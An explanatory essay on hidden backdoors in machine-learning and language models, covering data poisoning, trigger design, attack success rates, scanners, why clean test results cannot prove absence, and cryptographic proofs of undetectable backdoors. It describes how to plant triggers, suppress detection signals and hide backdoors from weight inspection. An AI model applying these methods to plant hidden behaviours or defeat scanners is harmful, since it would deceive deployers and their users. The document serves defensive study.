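# Testing trained models for hidden backdoors, and whether distillation and other defences remove them

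## What a backdoor is and how one gets into a model

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden conditional behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until its input contains a feature that the attacker chose in advance, and then it does what the attacker wanted. Backdoors are a practical problem because few organisations train the models they use. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, an organisation usually gets its model from a vendor or a public repository and has little or no view of the data and process that produced it. It therefore needs to know whether any test of the finished model can show that it contains no backdoor, and whether retraining the model, or training a new one to imitate it (distillation), would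 remove a backdoor that nobody has found.

### One backdoor in numbers

A small language model answers questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that he thinks it is Quito, the model answers Lima. If "Quartz ledger:" precedes the same question, the model agrees that the answer is Quito, and it will agree with any other wrong answer the user suggests. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built models that behave this way from open models with at most about half a billion parameters.

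The phrase is the *trigger*, and the agreement with wrong answers is the *payload*. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. In Khilar's models it was about 100%, over 96 test prompts. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It was about 88%, roughly what models reach on this task without poisoning. The *false trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the payload. Khilar gives no separate figure for it, but a false trigger in this task is a wrong answer, so the rate cannot exceed the roughly 12% of clean prompts that the model got wrong.

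Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured the false trigger rate in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. One of their models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned (trained further on a small, specialised dataset) to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed. It complied with 96% of requests that had the trigger, none that lacked it, and 7% of those with a similar-looking phrase in its place.

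| Measure | Khilar: agrees with wrong answers | Souly and colleagues: complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | about 100% | 96% |
| False trigger rate | at most about 12% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | about 88% | 75% on an easy science quiz |

Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the share of untriggered prompts on which the payload does not appear. This is one minus the false trigger rate, and it does not measure how well the model performs its tasks. Fine-tuning, rather than the backdoor, explains why the 75% in the table is below the original Llama's 95% on the same 100 questions. The fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions, and a version fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison scored 50%. The fair baseline for a backdoored model is therefore a clean model with the same training history.

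### Why the ordinary behaviour survives

Khilar put the trigger phrase on an eighth of the training prompts and paired those prompts with answers that agreed with the user. All other prompts were paired with honest answers, including some with decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:", that shared a word with the trigger. Training adjusts the weights step by step to make the target answers more probable. Poisoned and honest examples of the same question have conflicting target answers, and the trigger phrase distinguishes them. Training therefore tends to produce weights that detect the phrase and change the answer only when it is present, because such weights fit the whole training set.

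Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a conditional policy. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the attacker's target behaviour. Clean accuracy depends on $p^{b}$ alone. The honest examples, which usually make up most of the training set, hold $p^{b}$ in place throughout training, and a test set without the trigger never samples $p^{t}$ at all. Souly and colleagues checked a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point.

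The modern form of the attack goes back to image classifiers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy on a private validation set. They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. On images with the pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, so every one of these networks would have passed the customer's test.

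A backdoor in a traffic-sign detector gave similar results under less controlled conditions. The detector mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the 90% achieved by a detector without the backdoor. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. Some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present, while the other neurons were unaffected. This separation matches the two-branch formula, and it gave later researchers some reason to hope that they could find backdoors by examining a model's internals. The backdoor also partly survived when a simulated customer retrained the final layers to recognise Swedish signs.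 The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

### How little poison it takes

In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues found that the attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. Language models learn from a large part of the public web, and no attacker controls 10% of that. Later work on poisoning during pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text) assumed smaller shares, such as 0.1%, but a fixed percentage still means more documents as the corpus grows. If an attack's success depended on the percentage, large models would be safer than small ones, because they are usually trained on more text.

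Souly and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also did some runs with half and double the data, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

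The attack trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To measure success, the team compared the perplexity (a score for how improbable a text is) of the model's continuations with and without the trigger. They considered a rise of 50 enough to indicate visibly broken text. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

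The number of poisoned examples needed was also nearly constant in fine-tuning. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers into German, and it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the curves they fitted, the required number grows very slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, though they warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

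This is good evidence that a percentage of the training data is the wrong measure of how much poisoned data an attacker needs, but much weaker evidence that anyone could backdoor a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. In its account of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters and whether it holds for harder backdoor behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main obstacle is getting a chosen page into the training set at all, which the study assumes the attacker has already done.

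The team also did not put the gibberish models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. As a stand-in for that training, they fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell to nearly zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This test favours the defender, because the examples train directly against the payload, and a real defender does not know what the payload is.

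### Who plants it, and what the trigger can be

Data poisoning requires the least of an attacker, who only writes or alters some training examples while an honest developer does the training. A malicious trainer has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues let theirs change the data, the learning rate and anything else about the procedure, provided the finished network had the agreed architecture and accuracy. Such a trainer can also be an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows which defence the customer will use and designs the backdoor around it. Khilar simulated this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which someone who can only plant documents in a web crawl cannot do. The penalty suppressed the signal that Khilar's own detection method relies on. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and the method no longer identified the trigger.

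The remaining route is to edit the weights of a finished model directly, without training. Gu and colleagues did this in part by hand. Before the retraining on Swedish signs, they multiplied the weights leading into the sticker-detecting neurons by 20, which lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered images and by about seven points on clean ones. Khilar cites BadEdit, a more recent attack that plants backdoors in language models by direct editing. A defence that looks for poisoned documents can't detect a backdoor planted this way, because there are no such documents.

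The simplest triggers are a fixed string of characters or patch of pixels. Others depend on meaning or context. Souly and colleagues list triggers based on sentence structure, writing style, or a reference to events after the model's release. The sleeper-agent models that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 used the last kind. Souly and colleagues also point out that a trigger based on meaning or context could single out a social group whose members phrase their prompts alike. A third form combines one element in the instruction with another in the text it applies to, and neither has any effect alone. A search could conceivably enumerate short strings, but there is no complete list of contexts to try, so triggers that depend on context are much harder to find.

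Backdoors tend to respond to a wider range of inputs than their makers intended, so an examiner may not need to find the exact trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues took models with a five-token trigger and tried random subsets of the tokens. In their smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with part of the trigger. How much of the trigger was needed varied between models, with no clear relation to model size.

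### What the examiner has to work with

With *black-box access*, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. *White-box access* means having all the weights, which lets the examiner watch the model's internal activity and compute which changes to an input would push the output in a given direction. A *scanner* is a procedure that examines a finished model and reports whether it seems backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed theirs for someone who has only the model files.

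An examiner has even more to work with when they hold the weights together with the training data or a trusted earlier version of the model. Khilar assumes the examiner has the original model from which the suspect is derived, plus a handful of clean fine-tunes of it, and can therefore subtract the original's weights from the suspect's and study only what changed. This is realistic for a fine-tune of a well-known open model, but it doesn't help when the original is itself the suspect. Success rates for scanners mean little unless we know what access each scanner requires, since a customer who can only query a model cannot use a method that subtracts weights.

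### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor is easily confused with an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker searches for a change that exploits a weakness nobody planted, whereas someone planting a backdoor picks the trigger first and modifies the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

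Planted backdoors and accidental weaknesses have different origins, but they are much harder to tell apart by examining a model's weights. Reese and colleagues found that models pick up "natural trojans" on their own from shortcuts in the data, such as cows always standing on grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these just like planted triggers. If a scanner finds an input that reliably produces bad behaviour, the model has a weakness, which may be a good reason not to deploy it, but this doesn't show that anyone put the weakness there.

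### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a model is backdoored depends on what it would do on every possible input. A scanner can miss backdoored models or flag clean ones, so testing a scanner means counting both kinds of error over many models.

The question *Is this input a trigger?* concerns a single prompt at the moment of use. A defender can answer it well without changing the model. For six of Khilar's backdoors, deleting one recovered piece of the trigger from incoming prompts cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. The weights were unchanged, so the backdoor was still in place for anyone who ran the model without the filter.

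Testing whether a treatment has removed a backdoor means comparing attack success rates before and after, which requires the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor have the trigger, but a defender who suspects a backdoor and has not found one cannot make this comparison, on which nearly all published removal results rest. Scanning the treated model again is a poor substitute. In one of Khilar's models, later training on clean data had completely destroyed the backdoor, but the scanner still ranked a piece of its trigger first.

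## What a clean test result does and does not show

The statement "this model has no backdoor" means that no possible input produces the payload. One input that produces it disproves the statement, but 10,000 test prompts without a failure confirm it only for those prompts. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote of ordinary software that tests can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In another text, *Structured programming*, he explained that programs have far too many possible inputs for anyone to demonstrate correctness by sampling them.

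Tests can prove correctness if the set of inputs is finite and someone tries them all, so it is a little too strong to say that testing can never show the absence of bugs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself allowed this exception. Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review* quotes his example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that did a billion multiplications a second would now finish in about seven months. Whether faster hardware can help a search for backdoor triggers in the same way depends on how many possible triggers there are.

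### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an examiner draws $N$ prompts independently from some distribution $D$, and the model produces the payload on none of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a prompt from $D$ produces it. The chance of seeing no failure in $N$ tests is $(1-p)^N$. To find the largest $p$ that is still plausible at the conventional 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

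If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of catching a failure. Ten thousand paraphrases of fifty questions are not independent, so they support a much weaker claim.

Even for accidental failures this is a modest guarantee. A service that receives a million prompts a day from $D$ could still fail 300 times a day, and a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That requirement implies a mean time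 to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Engineers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

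Butler and Finelli also explained where the probability comes from, which matters more for backdoors than their waiting times. Software is correct or incorrect from the start and does not wear out. Its failures look random only because its surroundings supply random inputs. The $p$ in the rule of three therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. If someone else starts choosing the inputs, $p$ changes even if the program stays the same.

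The rule of three bounds the average failure rate, $\Pr_{x \sim D}[f(x) = 1] \le 3/N$, whereas ruling out a trigger requires the worst-case claim $\max_x f(x) = 0$. Suppose the trigger is one particular string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the examiner tests random five-token strings. Each test has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-24}$ of hitting the trigger, which is $10^{20}$ times smaller than the 0.03% bound. The attacker, however, types the trigger every time, so the failure rate on his inputs is the attack success rate, which was 96% for the Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned. Raising the number of tests to ten million would lower the bound to 0.00003% but would not change the attack success rate.

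### Trying every possible trigger

Instead of sampling, an examiner could try the candidate triggers one by one. The table shows how long this would take with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a million tests a second, assuming the trigger is an unbroken string at one fixed place in one prompt.

| Trigger length | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
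| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ | 4 years |
| 4 tokens | $6.25 \times 10^{18}$ | 200,000 years |
| 5 tokens | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 10 billion years |

Faster hardware helps very little. Each extra token multiplies the work by 50,000, so an examiner with a machine a thousand times faster still could not search strings even one token longer in the same time. A larger vocabulary also adds work. The largest in Khilar's experiments had 151,665 tokens, which gives more than 250 times as many five-token strings as in the table.

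Exhaustive testing can therefore prove that no single token, inserted at a specific place in a specific prompt, makes the tested model produce a specific payload when the model always picks its most probable next token. The proof no longer applies if any of these conditions changes.

Relaxing the condition on position adds little computation for single tokens. A prompt of 200 tokens has 201 places to insert one, so the search grows to ten million tests, which take ten seconds. For two tokens that need not be adjacent, the search grows from 42 minutes to about a year and a half. Relaxing the condition on the prompt adds far more. If the trigger works only in combination with a certain instruction, the examiner has to repeat the search for every possible instruction, and the number of possible instructions is unlimited.

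An examiner cannot list the candidates for a trigger based on meaning, but someone who suspects the right meaning may still find the trigger easily, because thousands of different wordings may set off the same backdoor and any one of them is enough to expose it. Fixed phrases can also be easier to find than they seem, because models often respond to fragments of them. The examiner does not know beforehand how much either effect will help, so a failed search still does not prove that the model has no backdoor.

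The examiner must also recognise the payload, which is harder when it is a subtle security flaw in generated code than when it is a wrong capital city. Butler and Finelli noted that a test often takes much longer than running the program because someone has to check whether the answer is correct.

The last condition, always picking the most probable token, matters because chatbots usually generate text partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable token. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. One harmless answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that other answers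 to the same prompt will be harmless.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They push the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. However, each estimate starts from a given prompt. If that prompt lacks the trigger, the method gives a better estimate of the model's baseline behaviour without showing how the model behaves when triggered.

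### Coverage

Software engineers can partly answer Dijkstra's point by measuring *coverage*, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have run. If a program contains a secret password check, a coverage tool will report that no test has run the branch behind it, and an engineer can then read that branch. This works because hidden behaviour in ordinary software is usually in code that doesn't run on normal inputs.

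Most neural networks have no such branches. They use all their layers on every input, so the first test prompt achieves full coverage in the usual sense. An examiner could instead count the neurons that the tests have activated. This might have worked for the traffic-sign detector that Gu and colleagues attacked, since some of its neurons became active only when the sticker was present.

But an attacker does not need to give the backdoor its own neurons. If the trigger is "quartz" and "ledger" together, both ordinary words, a test suite could activate every neuron involved in reading them without ever combining the two. Testing all combinations of neurons is no more feasible than testing all combinations of tokens. In one 32-layer model, Khilar found that no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. The behaviour was spread out and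 partly redundant, so no single inactive component would have revealed it.

### Red-teaming as guided search

Red-teaming means looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. An automated red-teaming program scores each attempt by how close the model came to misbehaving, then keeps changing the most promising attempts. This can be far more efficient than trying every possible input, provided that inputs closer to the trigger score better.

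The search in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies on part of a trigger having some effect on its own. There are about $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens, or 27 trillion for three tokens. The procedure ranks all single tokens by how far each one pushes a small sentiment classifier towards the suspected answer. It keeps the best 20, tries adding every other token to each, and repeats, so it reaches three-token phrases after testing at most about five million candidates. The trigger was "Tell me seriously", and the word "seriously" alone ranked among the top five tokens in all five poisoned models. If each word had had no effect without the other two, the first ranking would have been useless and the examiner would have had to search all 27 trillion candidates.

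The evidence is mixed on how often real triggers leave such a trail. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did. An attacker can also deliberately remove the trail by using a trigger that works like a cryptographic signature, so that an almost correct input has no more effect than any other wrong input.

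A search can miss a behaviour because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a good candidate and misses a better one (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A failed search also doesn't give a probability for the behaviour, because it is designed to move away from the distribution in which a probability would have meaning (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). It is evidence that the behaviour is absent only to the extent that the same search has found comparable triggers in other models.

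### Estimating what the sample did not contain

Testers can also use test results to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the tests. Butler and Finelli examined an early version of this approach, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line reached the reliability required for a flight-control system after 23 fixes. Even if the trend held that far, testers would need about 340,000 years to come across the 23rd bug. Butler and Finelli objected to the testing time, but backdoors pose a more basic problem, because a bug planted by an attacker need not follow the trend of accidental ones.

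Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, extended the problem to language models. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers and asked how often random inputs would make a chosen token the most probable output. They first ran about four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

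The best methods used importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution $q$, which makes the rare output more common. They then weight each success by $p(x)/q(x)$, the input's probability under the original distribution $p$ divided by its probability under $q$, so that inputs which $q$ produces too often count for less:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[f(x) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)\right].$$

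The formula is exact, but the estimate is zero unless the search finds an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is red-teaming with weights applied to the inputs, so it fails on the same triggers as red-teaming. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that these methods often return zero for the rarest outputs. Someone looking for a backdoor learns no more from such a zero than from the clean result that prompted the search.

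Splitting a rare event into a series of less rare ones makes its probability easier to estimate. Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations on them, and repeat. They then multiply the proportions kept at each step to get the final probability. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often nonsense-like prompts make models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. The method needs severity to increase by degrees, as the length of an answer does. Reaching a probability of $3 \times 10^{-24}$ by keeping a tenth of the prompts at each step would take more than twenty levels of severity, and a backdoor that stays inactive until the whole trigger is present has no intermediate levels. Eshra and colleagues also stress that their probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts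 and are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in actual use.

Wu and Hilton wanted a method that would work even when nobody can find a triggering input. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input using the hash function SHA-256. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Their own attempt records the model's internal activity just before its output on $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. Assuming that the two parts are also independent, it then pairs every first part with every second part, which yields $n^2$ artificial records from $n$ real ones. This method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

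Parulekar and Liu found that the independence assumption tends to produce overestimates. They fit a smooth distribution to the internal activity and explore its extremes step by step. Their method was often more accurate in the same tiny models, but its guarantee holds only to the extent that the fitted distribution matches the real one.

Neither version of the method can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one if their internal activity is identical on every input without the trigger and the examiner's sample does not include the trigger. Both models then produce the same data, so the method must give them the same estimate. Real backdoors may slightly disturb activity on ordinary inputs, and an examiner may be able to use that, but the evidence then comes from the disturbance and not from the extrapolation.

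Jones and colleagues extrapolate from behaviour instead. For each test query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance $p$ that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory implies that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score once it is high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

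The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the most extreme queries follow the trend of less extreme ones. A backdoor violates the second assumption even if the first holds. The elicitation probability is near zero without the trigger and near one with it, so a line fitted to queries without the trigger does not predict the results for queries that contain it. An attacker who starts using the trigger after release also violates the first assumption. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes in the query distribution, and they warn that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

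An estimate of this kind could establish the absence of a backdoor in one way. If a model might behave well only during tests, Wu and Hilton suggest testing it on a distribution wide enough to give every input it could later receive a nonzero probability. If every input has a probability of at least $\delta$, and the estimated chance of failure is reliably below $\delta$, then no input fails. For all strings of five tokens, $\delta$ is about $3 \times 10^{-24}$, while the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments had probabilities around $10^{-9}$. Failure would also have to be defined so strictly that a clean model never meets the definition by accident, since one harmless false alarm among the $3 \times 10^{23}$ strings would raise the true probability of failure to $\delta$.

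## Proofs that a backdoor can be impossible to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors have triggers no efficient search can find, so improving a failed search will not always help. Like most of modern cryptography, their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve.

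In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it make the model approve any customer's application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank has the model and wants to know whether such a key exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier $h$, which assigns each input to class $-1$ or $1$. The dishonest one produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ puts in the other class, so that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The trigger is therefore a small change that may differ between inputs, and the payload is the wrong class.

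The backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every efficient test $A$ flags models from the two procedures almost equally often:

$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c > 0$. The backdoor is black-box or white-box undetectable depending on the test's access to the model.

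Suppose an honest training procedure always produced models without adversarial examples, and someone found a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to the backdoored model would then have an adversarial example, but by this definition, an efficient certifier that approved the honest models would also approve the backdoored ones.

### A trigger that nobody can forge

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer computes it with a private signing key, and anyone can check it with a public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many other signed messages. Phone makers sign software updates this way. The phone contains the verification key, so it can recognise a genuine update but cannot sign one.

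Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler backdoor without signatures. They divide the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and choose one secret bit for each, which specifies whether the number of non-negative values in that group must be odd or even. The backdoor switches on when every group meets its condition. For a random choice of secret bits, any given input triggers the backdoor with probability $2^{-n}$, so random tests would practically never find it. The attacker, however, can make any input trigger it by changing at most $n$ coordinates. Anyone else can also use the backdoor if they read the secret bits in the weights or collect enough triggered inputs to work them out.

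Signatures solve this problem. The attacker treats each input as having three parts: the main content $w$, a single bit $y$, and a stretch of bits $\sigma$ that could hold a signature. The altered model checks the signature before doing anything else:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

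To use the backdoor, the attacker sets $y$ according to the answer he wants, signs $(w, y)$, and writes the signature over $\sigma$. With an $n$-bit signature, this changes at most $n + 1$ bits. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, has 512-bit signatures. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so an attacker could store the signature in the last bit of each pixel's brightness, where nobody would see it.

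The proof shows that finding the backdoor would amount to forging a signature:

1. Suppose someone has an efficient method for finding an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ give different answers.
2. A forger who has the verification key but not the signing key can build $\tilde h$ herself, because the model only ever verifies signatures.
3. She runs the method on her copy and gets an input $(w, y, \sigma)$.
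4. The two models agree whenever the signature is invalid, so $\sigma$ must be a valid signature of $(w, y)$. The forger has produced it without the signing key, which the security of the scheme rules out.

The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, because both models answer every query identically unless a query contains a forged signature. A guided search does not help, since an almost valid signature produces the same output as any other invalid one. The best known attacks on Ed25519 take about $2^{128}$ operations on ordinary computers, or $3 \times 10^{38}$, which is $10^{15}$ times the number of five-token strings in the exhaustive search.

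The construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but if they don't, ordinary digital signatures are insecure too.

White-box access doesn't help anyone find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the forger in the proof already has everything the model contains. It may well reveal that there is a backdoor, though. Assessing loans doesn't require verifying signatures, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the part of the loan model that does so. They show that, with signatures based on lattice problems, this part fits into a network only four layers deep. An examiner who recognised it would know that the model was backdoored and could extract the verification key to block signed inputs, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

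Someone who only has records of past attacks is worse off, because each signature is valid for only one message and an old triggered input can't be used to build a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. It would defeat the kind of filter that worked on Khilar's backdoors.

Retraining may not remove the signature check either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to how it affects the network's output on the training examples. The signature check fails on every example the customer has, so it contributes nothing to the output. In most natural versions of the construction, the gradient for its weights is therefore zero, and they do not change. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove an extreme version, in which three copies of a network run side by side and take a majority vote. Changing any single weight leaves the output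 the same, so gradient descent changes nothing. But a customer would soon notice that such a network could not learn anything new. The argument also covers only training objectives computed from the network's outputs. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would still gradually weaken the signature check.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

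For white-box undetectability, the attacker needs weights that look just like those of an honest model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for *random Fourier features*, a method in which the first layer is random and only the last layer learns. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

Each $g_i$ is a vector of independent, normally distributed numbers, $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is its inner product with the input $x$, and $b_i$ is a random shift. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

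The attacker chooses a secret vector $s$ as the key. He then draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal, except that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ always lands very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Viewed along the direction of $s$, the vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". To change the model's answer on an input, the attacker adds $s$ to it. If $\langle g_i, s\rangle \approx k + \tfrac{1}{2}$ for a whole number $k$, then

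$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x + s\rangle + b_i)\bigr) \approx \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + (2k+1)\pi\bigr) = -\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr).$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and the input moves to the other class. This works for any weights $w_i$, provided the original sum was not almost zero, so the attacker can train the last layer honestly on the customer's own data.

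An examiner with all the weights has to decide whether the vectors $g_i$ are normal or come from the pancake distribution. The layers are obvious to someone who knows $s$, but in high dimensions there are far too many directions to search without it. Cryptographers call the underlying problem continuous learning with errors (CLWE). Bruna and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such lattice problems. A working backdoor detector would solve CLWE, because anyone could take vectors of unknown origin, train a last layer on top of them, and run the detector on the result to learn where the vectors came from.

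Because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, the company could give a customer a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, even if the model is backdoored. To prevent such tampering, the customer has to provide the random numbers or generate them jointly with the company. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this solution helps customers who are buying only computing power. It's much harder for those who also rely on the company's expertise to design the training.

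A similar result holds for random networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Here the attacker draws the first layer's weights with slightly too much variance along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Moving an input along this direction makes the inputs to the ReLUs vary more, which lets the attacker raise the network's output. Detecting the backdoor means solving *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of points is stretched along some unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, in which one must detect a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph. This requires a stronger assumption than the lattice result does, because planted clique has to be hard on typical random graphs, while the lattice problem only has to be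 hard for some lattices.

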